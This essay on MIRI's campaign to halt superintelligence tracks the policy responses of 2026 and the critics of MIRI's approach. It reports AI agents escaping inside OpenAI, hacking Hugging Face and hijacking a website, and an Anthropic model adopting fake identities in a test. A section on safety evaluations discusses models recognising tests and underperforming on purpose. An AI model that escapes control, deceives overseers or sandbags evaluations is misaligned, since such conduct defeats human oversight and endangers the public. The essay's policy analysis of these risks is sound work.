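MIRI's researchers listed an escaped AI as a case for later study but did not assess it, though one was already in the news. In May, AI agents at OpenAI began to break loose inside the company and reach the internet, and by July they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) also describes a German website that OpenAI's agents took over and used as a message board, and a British government test in which an Anthropic model adopted several fake identities.

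These incidents meet some of MIRI's conditions very well. AI systems clearly caused them, and there was no terrorist or foreign government to blame. They also surprised people who study the subject. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

They were less visceral because the agents broke into computer systems, and most people could only read about it. The story also came out in pieces. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack at the end of July, outside investigators showed in late August that it was worse than the company had implied, and in September Reuters revealed the German case, which OpenAI's executives had known about for weeks.

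Reactions to the attack were divided. Senator Bernie Sanders read accounts of it and called for an immediate pause, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". Soares had also invoked COVID-19, but to make the opposite point.

### What Washington did

At first, Congress did very little. Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each asked for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule them. A congressional staff member told Irwin that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". When Irwin wrote on 4 September, she could find no committee preparing a hearing.

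The calendar was part of the explanation. The Senate was away until the middle of September, and House leaders had just cancelled two weeks of sessions so that members could campaign for the November elections. Congress also had to handle a budget and a war with Iran. This differs somewhat from the failure Soares described, since many members had not weighed the danger and then rejected a halt. But a halt has to compete with other business for their time, and by the time they return they may have half forgotten a warning given in an election year.

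On 3 September, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The text that Sanders and Casar published on 23 September would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a model, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

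The bill resembles MIRI's proposal in its aim but not in how it works. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to what most researchers call AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI. Read literally, the ban might already apply to the model.

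Both definitions depend on a model's abilities, which developers cannot reliably predict before training, whereas MIRI's draft limits computing power. The bill would also ban what it calls precursors to superintelligence, such as a model's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions. Regulators could test for these before a model became superintelligent, though they would have to decide how much deception to allow.

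The larger difference is that the bill would bind only the United States. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Until one was reached, Chinese companies could continue developing it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

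Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, nevertheless thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill still had no number on 23 September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

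*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in early September that Britain also had a bill seeking a ban. A British law could bind Google DeepMind's laboratory in London, but it would not stop the American and Chinese companies that train most frontier models.

Other proposals in Congress were more modest. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that the act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) thought in October that a deal on this bill was still a long way off.

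They also reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". Unlike MIRI's off switch, a kill switch turns off only one misbehaving model, and the company can then train another. Guthrie's support matters mainly because his committee could hold hearings and advance a bill.

The White House resisted broad regulation but did not ignore the incidents. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the force used its first meeting to commission a report on the risks from AI, including the risk of losing control of models, and asked an official to set up incident reporting. A government would need this kind of information if it later wanted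 a halt, but it could just as easily use it to make a race somewhat safer.

States moved faster. In September, California's governor ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. In November, Jurkovic argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) that people who wanted a pause within a year should lobby California or the AI companies. He recommended lobbying Congress and the White House for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He was writing for people who expect superintelligence very soon, perhaps in early 2028, so a campaign that took six to ten years to succeed would be too late for them.

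Soares expected a warning shot to change little, and Washington's response so far supports him more than it refutes him. A serious incident led to requests for hearings, several bills and a task force, but no federal limit on training more powerful AI. It is still early, though, and the incident helped to put a ban on superintelligence before Congress. Sanders is the most prominent person to have proposed one.

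### What the polls measure

The public is more worried than Congress's response suggests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, included in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

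Given these numbers, it is hard to argue that ordinary people will never take the danger seriously. But neither poll measured support for a treaty. Someone who is "somewhat" concerned about extinction may be more concerned about losing their job, or may want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. MIRI's agreement would also let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which a person can oppose while still wanting slower AI. As a hypothetical example, if two-thirds of the 73% wanted binding limits and half of those would accept the inspectors, about a quarter of Americans would support the agreement.

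People also want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In another survey Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Some voters who oppose a new data centre because of its electricity use might accept one that used less. MIRI would welcome their votes but could not count on them to support a worldwide limit on training.

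The November elections were similarly ambiguous. In *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the results as a success for people who want AI regulation. Tomorrow Together, a campaign group that supports limits on AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more voters said the same of corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks think it is unclear how much AI affected the results.

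Campaign money also shifted towards AI safety. The campaign group Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors to discourage regulation of AI. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favoured AI safety had become major funders. This should make members of Congress less afraid to vote for regulation, but it doesn't give them a reason to choose a halt over a milder law that also pleases worried voters.

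### China and the United Nations

By the end of 2026 MIRI had a public sign, which it had lacked in 2023, that the Chinese government took the risk of extinction seriously. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

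An essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but given the journal's position, the Party's leaders probably don't object to the subject. Each country must also believe the other is frightened, and the essay helps with that. An American official who thinks China would use a halt to catch up now has to explain why the Party's own journal is warning its members about loss of control.

China's public response to an American call for a slowdown was much colder. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down and urging Washington to hold China back. The Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" (Linford, 2026, *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*). Any government would find it hard to welcome a slowdown that came with a plan to weaken it, so the ministry's reply is weak evidence of how China would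 answer an offer to stop together. In the same week, China's intelligence chief warned that AI could threaten the Party's rule, which gives the Party its own reason to want control over the technology.

The leaders of OpenAI and xAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the US government rejected it. People who doubted a halt would happen had often imagined the reverse, with governments trying to restrain unwilling companies. The companies did not stop on their own, however, and later that month Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day.

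Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. He described superintelligence as a prize, which is close to what people around MIRI had feared would result from raising the alarm.

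Linford (2026) reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN to create an AI watchdog with the power to check whether countries were complying with rules. Neither the United States nor China was among them, and OpenAI promoted a rival set of rules led by the United States. Such a watchdog might develop useful inspection methods, but without the two countries that have most of the computing power, it could inspect few of the most important sites.

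Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington that same week, and AI safety was expected to be a central subject. Sanders urged them to agree to ban superintelligence, and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be closer to the early stages of MIRI's path than to a halt, and might be easier for both leaders to accept.

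The two governments kept competing after the visit. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. In November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, a rule the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month. Officials who enforce these rules will learn more about where chips are and who uses them, which they would also need to know to enforce a halt. But each government is restricting the other's AI, not its own. China may also become less willing to tell American inspectors where its chips are if it expects Washington to use that information against it.

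### How much of this did MIRI cause?

In September 2026, MIRI's leaders looked back on the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). They note that the book was an instant bestseller. Its admirers included Yoshua Bengio, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January. But the changes they describe also include the rapid progress of AI agents, Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack as well as a national intelligence agency, and the escapes at OpenAI. They wrote that "we need all hands on deck" and gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book to mark the anniversary.

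The book probably helped to make the subject respectable. A personal essay, *Today might be my last birthday*, describes a change of mind much like MIRI's. The writer used to think governments could not be sane enough to intervene, and now thinks some officials will listen to scientists. The essay gives several reasons for the change, including the 2023 statement on extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the prominent people who had endorsed the book, but MIRI can take most of the credit only for the book.

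It is harder to show that the book changed public opinion. The introduction to a 2026 podcast episode with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, describes a public that had moved on from the warnings of 2023 and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. If that was accurate, a bestseller about extinction had not been enough to keep people's attention some months after it came out.

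The summer's incidents better explain the timing of the new alarm. Irwin traces Sanders's call for a ban to widely read posts about the Hugging Face attack, one of them by an investigator who didn't need MIRI's book to find the attack disturbing. Sanders had asked for a pause before, but he demanded a permanent ban within days of those posts.

Then, on 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that his message had 169 million views within a week. Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies, so readers could take his warning as an insider's report. MIRI has argued for years that the companies are reckless, but it could not have provided such a report itself.

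MIRI may have influenced what people ask for more than how worried they are. When the incidents came, campaigners already had a draft agreement, a book that explained why a pause of a few months would not be enough, and a simple demand to ban superintelligence. Having a policy ready when people want one is the last condition in MIRI's own framework. Others had also done preparatory work, including Miotti and the organisers of the earlier calls for a pause. The bill by Sanders and Casar differs from MIRI's draft in so many ways that the resemblance between them is weak evidence of who influenced the bill.

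In November MIRI tried to reach a wider audience through a global advertising campaign called "Do Not Accept", which compares the risk of superintelligence to terms and conditions the public never agreed to. It planned to show a video in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) praised the attempt but doubted that it would persuade anyone new to the subject. The advertisement doesn't define superintelligence, and some viewers may think the term is Trump's new name for AI. It also evokes the loss of everything people love without explaining why superintelligence would cause it.

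Another reader replied that this seemed fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. That may be enough to win votes. But a voter who dislikes AI companies and doesn't know why superintelligence would be dangerous could settle for a law that fines the companies, or for an American superintelligence controlled by the government.

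## Why does MIRI ask for a halt and not for lighter regulation?

MIRI's researchers now have more hope that governments could stop AI development than that they could supervise it. They doubt that regulators could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, and they expect ordinary lawmaking to weaken any rule strict enough to help. MIRI has held both doubts since the years when it expected little of governments. A halt avoids the first problem, because inspectors can count chips without evaluating an AI's goals. Lawmaking could still weaken a halt, so MIRI has been reluctant to soften its demand.

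### Four possible futures

In May 2025, two members of MIRI's governance team compared a halt with the alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and judge each on four risks: people might lose control of AI, someone might misuse it (for instance, to make a biological weapon), great powers might go to war over it, or the world might become stuck with bad values or a permanent dictatorship, which they call "lock-in".

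| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgements and are not based on figures. They also assume that each scenario comes about, so they leave out the chance that governments try for a halt and fail. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt.

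In the US national project, the American government takes charge of AI development and races to build superintelligence before China does. It then uses the superintelligence to gain a lead no other country can challenge, and makes everyone else stop. Barnett and Scher take this idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Barnett and Scher name seven challenges the project would have to overcome, such as keeping its lead, avoiding war, and preventing officials from using the AI to seize power. If the project had an independent 80% chance of overcoming each challenge, it would have only about a 21% chance of overcoming all seven.

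The project resembles MIRI's own 2017 plan, but with a government in place of a small, careful group. Barnett and Scher call the project reckless because they expect a superintelligence built in a race to be misaligned, in which case winning the race would not save anyone.

Light-touch regulation is close to the situation in 2025. Companies stay in charge, and governments perhaps help them protect their models from theft. This is the easiest course and brings economic benefits soonest. Barnett and Scher think it can't last, because companies would race each other, foreign spies would steal the best models, and governments would step in once AI began to affect national security.

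Barnett and Scher write that a treaty banning misaligned AI while broadly allowing AI to become more capable is "currently impossible", because nobody can reliably tell which systems are misaligned. This argument is central to MIRI's case against lighter measures. They are responding to people who hope that the light-touch world could end in a treaty under which the United States and China monitor each other's projects while both keep improving their AI.

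Countries could hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres. Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a version of this in 2025. It needs little cooperation, but each country has to see what its rival is doing and be able to stop it in time. Security at AI projects would have to keep out terrorists without keeping out foreign spies. Sabotage might also stop working as each side improved its defences. Countries could make the arrangement more stable by letting each other monitor their data centres, but it would then start to resemble MIRI's off switch.

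None of the four scenarios includes strict national regulation that requires every developer of powerful AI to have a licence, though many people would see that as the obvious alternative to a halt. Barnett and Scher mention inspections and mandatory safety standards mainly as ways to improve the light-touch world, which makes a halt look better by comparison. The team's main argument against licensing is in its earlier work on safety tests, which is relevant because a regulator needs some way to decide who gets a licence.

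### What a safety test can show

AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual method. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, such as hacking. They design simpler tasks to stand in for the harmful ones and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company should hold it back or deal with the risk. If the model fails, the company assumes it is safe to release. Before training a more capable model, evaluators look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

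This method relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and must have got the model to perform at its best. A model that fails the simpler task must also be unable to do the harmful one. Barnett and Thiergart list ten such assumptions, three about existing models and seven about future ones, and argue that developers cannot yet justify many of them.

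A month later, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gave an example of how badly evaluators can underestimate a model. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a group of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When Google researchers ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. A test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that it lacks one.

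This is less of a problem when the danger comes from criminals. Evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at finding a model's harmful uses, and the company can help by giving them a version without safety training. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. But an AI acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found. It might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Developers may be able to prevent this by training the model on good answers, but only for tasks that people already know how to do.

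The test may also come too late. Dangerous abilities might appear at the same time as their precursors, and a misaligned model might do serious harm during training or internal use. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 support this worry because they began inside the company, though those agents were far from superintelligent.

Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and have outside experts check them. If the justifications were inadequate, development would stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody knows how to justify several of these assumptions for AI that acts on its own. A regulator who agreed would have to stop frontier development immediately, even though the proposal looks like ordinary regulation.

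If MIRI is right, nobody could withdraw a misaligned superintelligence the way regulators withdraw a harmful drug. Regulators approve new drugs even though nobody can prove that they have no unknown side effects. If a drug turns out to be harmful, regulators can withdraw it, and most people will never have taken it. The comparison with drugs fits weaker AI much better, so the case for licensing weaker AI is much stronger.

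Barnett and Thiergart admit they have no adequate replacement for tests. In the meantime, they recommend independent audits, better security and cautious "red lines" at which companies would stop development. They still want companies to run tests, because a bad result can reveal a danger.

### Why a halt is easier to judge

Governments would face the same problem when deciding whether AI development could resume. A footnote to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* warns that regulators may find it hard to tell when this is safe. This gives Soares a further reason to prefer human enhancement to building AGI, since officials could more easily see whether enhancement had worked. He also expects enhancement to be much less risky.

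A licensing system would require officials to judge whether every powerful new model was safe, while its developer's experts and lawyers argued that it was. Officials enforcing a halt would mostly check how many chips a site had and how many operations a training run had taken. MIRI's draft agreement therefore limits computing power and research, and does not depend on an agreed test of alignment.

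Officials would still have to make some difficult judgements about which research to ban, and they would need evidence about alignment before ending the halt, but they would have years to gather it. If they set the computing limit too low, the world would miss out on some useful AI, but they could raise the limit later. Setting it too high could make the halt fail as badly as a licence granted by mistake.

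### "Shut it down"

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy with the stated objective "Shut it Down". Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that politicians form coalitions by trading small concessions. She feared that this bargaining would turn most laws meant to keep humanity alive into "ineffective compromises". She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

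Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and not to risk MIRI's credibility by sounding strange. She replied that many other organisations were already doing this, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker version in public. She also thought audiences were tired of political spin. Above all, she did not believe that a softened message would persuade anyone to take a measure as drastic as a halt.

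That last point is hard to dispute. A politician who has heard only that AI needs sensible safeguards has no reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. It is less clear that MIRI can leave diplomacy to others. Opponents of regulation may use MIRI's demands to make every group worried about AI look extreme. The demands could also help the other groups by making a modest law look moderate by comparison. Duleba accepted that people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings for a while, and that she was probably making some mistakes.

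MIRI most wanted to reach politicians, their staff and their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think it had to. It also wanted to reach the general public, because politicians pay attention to their voters. It left organising protests and demonstrating frightening AI abilities to other groups.

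MIRI's staff tried to be careful as well as blunt. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, an employee wrote that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not", and blamed the team's very high standards for six months of disappointing output.

### Lesser laws as first steps

MIRI has also been willing to work on proposals more modest than a halt. Less than two weeks before it published its strategy, MIRI (2024) sent comments to Senator Mitt Romney's office on a framework for reducing extreme risks from AI. In the strategy, MIRI asked governments and laboratories to build an off switch if they weren't ready to halt.

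A clearer example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. The bill would create a programme at the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of harmful AI incidents (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025), but it would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

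*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the MIRI governance team's website, nevertheless calls the bill "a great first step", though the post gives its author's personal views. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would have to give the department the system's weights, design and training data. The department would study dangers such as loss of control, and within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licences or a new agency. The bill also allows for nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

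The post also points out that the bill does not deal with superintelligence built abroad. It adds that the bill requires disclosure only before release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without telling the government.

Barnett and Thiergart wrote at length about the limits of tests, but they mainly objected to treating a good result as proof of safety. Someone at MIRI can therefore still welcome a testing programme. The post supports the programme because it would teach officials about AI, give them practice in assessing it, and make the United States more credible in negotiations with other countries, all of which would be useful if officials later wanted a halt. Barnett and Scher suggest export controls and reporting requirements for the same reason.

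On this view, a weak law is worth having if it makes a halt easier later. A law that certified models as safe might make a halt harder, even if it made some models safer, because politicians could conclude they had dealt with the problem. It is not always possible to predict which effect a law will have. New officials might learn enough to ask for more power, or the companies they supervise might persuade them that the existing rules are enough.

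### The case for lighter measures

Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, made one of the best arguments for a different approach in the January 2024 update. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought MIRI's advantage was research and wanted more of it to support safety standards and other regulation. She wanted to aim this work at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers at AI laboratories, who she thought needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing laboratories and building agreement among researchers to achieve more than regulation.

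Almost three years later, Thiergart appears to have been right that regulation would be slow, but it is harder to say whether influencing the laboratories would have achieved more. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies supported a slowdown, but the companies continued to release new models. Laboratories face competition even when their leaders understand the danger. Thiergart also did the kind of research she had recommended, and her papers with Barnett showed that evaluators were far from being able to measure safety.

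The blogger Scott Alexander gives a fuller defence of gradual measures in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, written shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He describes moderates like himself as putting the chance that AI turns against humanity at perhaps 5%, 15% or 30%. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and study how AI systems form goals. They hope to decide on stronger measures later, when they understand the danger better and have more public support. According to Alexander, MIRI considers this approach as inadequate as wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid.

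Alexander also explains why people usually wait for better evidence before acting on a frightening prediction. Without this habit, they would have upended society dozens of times for disasters that never happened. Fear of overpopulation did lead to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, but waiting left countries unprepared for COVID-19. Alexander thinks that AI is more worrying than most predicted disasters, and that people should prevent the danger instead of reacting to it.

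The value of lighter measures depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If it takes years, developers might catch weak models misbehaving in time to fix the problem, and rules on testing and reporting would help. Alexander complains that the book's account of an AI takeover relies on a new technique that makes one AI dangerous very quickly. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that companies would waste any extra time. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for both sides, since AI systems misbehaved while people could still stop them, but their developers went on building stronger ones.

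Alexander agrees that a treaty "makes total sense" if the book is right about the danger. The invented figures below show how he and MIRI could agree on each campaign's chance of success and still choose different campaigns. Both columns assume a 50% chance for a campaign for lighter rules and a 2% chance for a campaign for a halt.

| Invented figures | A moderate | Someone at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
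| Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | 20% | 95% |
| With lighter rules | 15% | 94% |
| With a halt | 5% | 35% |
| Expected reduction from campaigning for lighter rules | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected reduction from campaigning for a halt | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |

The moderate does better campaigning for lighter rules, and the person at MIRI does better campaigning for a halt. They disagree mainly about how much good lighter rules would do. But the example assumes that neither campaign affects the other. If a law like Hawley and Blumenthal's made a halt even slightly more likely, the person at MIRI would have a much stronger reason to support it.

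Alexander mainly criticizes the book's proposal for spending too long on how to control chips and too little on how to get countries to agree. He never doubted that the major powers could enforce a ban once they all wanted one. The book asks leaders to say they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote. MIRI's governance team later answered more fully with a staged path to an agreement, which begins with steps many moderates could support.

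He would also have said less about bombing data centres, a part that hostile critics love to quote. He thinks it would have been enough to say that the treaty would follow the usual methods of arms control. MIRI argues that clear threats deter better. That is a reason for governments to be clear with each other, but it doesn't require a book for the general public to dwell on the threat.

### Resilience instead of a halt

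Other critics think MIRI's whole approach gives too much weight to what AI can do and too little to how society responds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Two of the three had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and that people should not think of it as a separate species.

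Kapoor and colleagues write that many AI executives expect superintelligence to sweep such obstacles aside. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and rely mainly on slowing AI down. They don't name MIRI, but MIRI fits the description. Kapoor and colleagues would rather reform institutions and make society more resilient to harm. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands.

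They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they are testing it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote. If AI remains much worse at open-ended research than at tasks whose results are easy to check, institutions will have more time to adapt, and the case for an immediate halt will be weaker.

Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up with new weapons. They expect biological weapons to be much easier to use than to defend against, and threats of retaliation do not deter a suicidal terrorist. A society relying on defence would need it to work in every area where a failure could be catastrophic.

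The two sides also disagree about what would slow a superintelligence. Clinical trials delay a drug company because the company obeys the law, but they would not delay an AI that had escaped its owners and ignored the law. It might still have to wait for people to build factories and power stations, or find a way to build them itself. Some of the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues describe could therefore remain even if MIRI is right about misalignment, but laws and professional rules would be among the first to fail.

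Resilience and a halt can also support each other. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and MIRI would use some of that time to protect critical infrastructure. Power companies and hospitals can improve their defences now, without waiting for the United States and China to reach an agreement.

### Who would control the off switch?

Whoever had the power to enforce a halt might abuse it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that centralised control of computing power "poses a major risk of authoritarian control". They rate the risk of lock-in as medium under a halt, the same as under light-touch regulation. Some people prefer light-touch regulation because several competing companies might spread power more evenly than one government project would. Barnett and Scher are unsure about this, because they think AI could still produce enormous inequality and one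 person or group could still use it to seize power.

MIRI argues that a halt carries less risk of one country dominating the others than the US national project does. A government with the only aligned superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country. A government enforcing a halt could inspect data centres and forbid research, which is a great deal of power but much less than a superintelligence might give it. MIRI also wants many countries to enforce the halt together under the same rules, so that no single government could easily use it against the others.

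MIRI's later draft agreement offers less of this protection because it puts the United States and China in charge. Each country's veto would help stop the other from using the agreement for its own ends. But if the two agreed to abuse the system together, the vetoes would not protect other countries, or Americans and Chinese who opposed their own governments.

The danger could also grow the longer a halt lasted, because as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to monitor smaller computers and more of the people who use them. Barnett and Scher recommend monitoring methods that reveal as little as possible about what people are doing, but leave it to future research to work out how governments could centralise this much control without becoming authoritarian.
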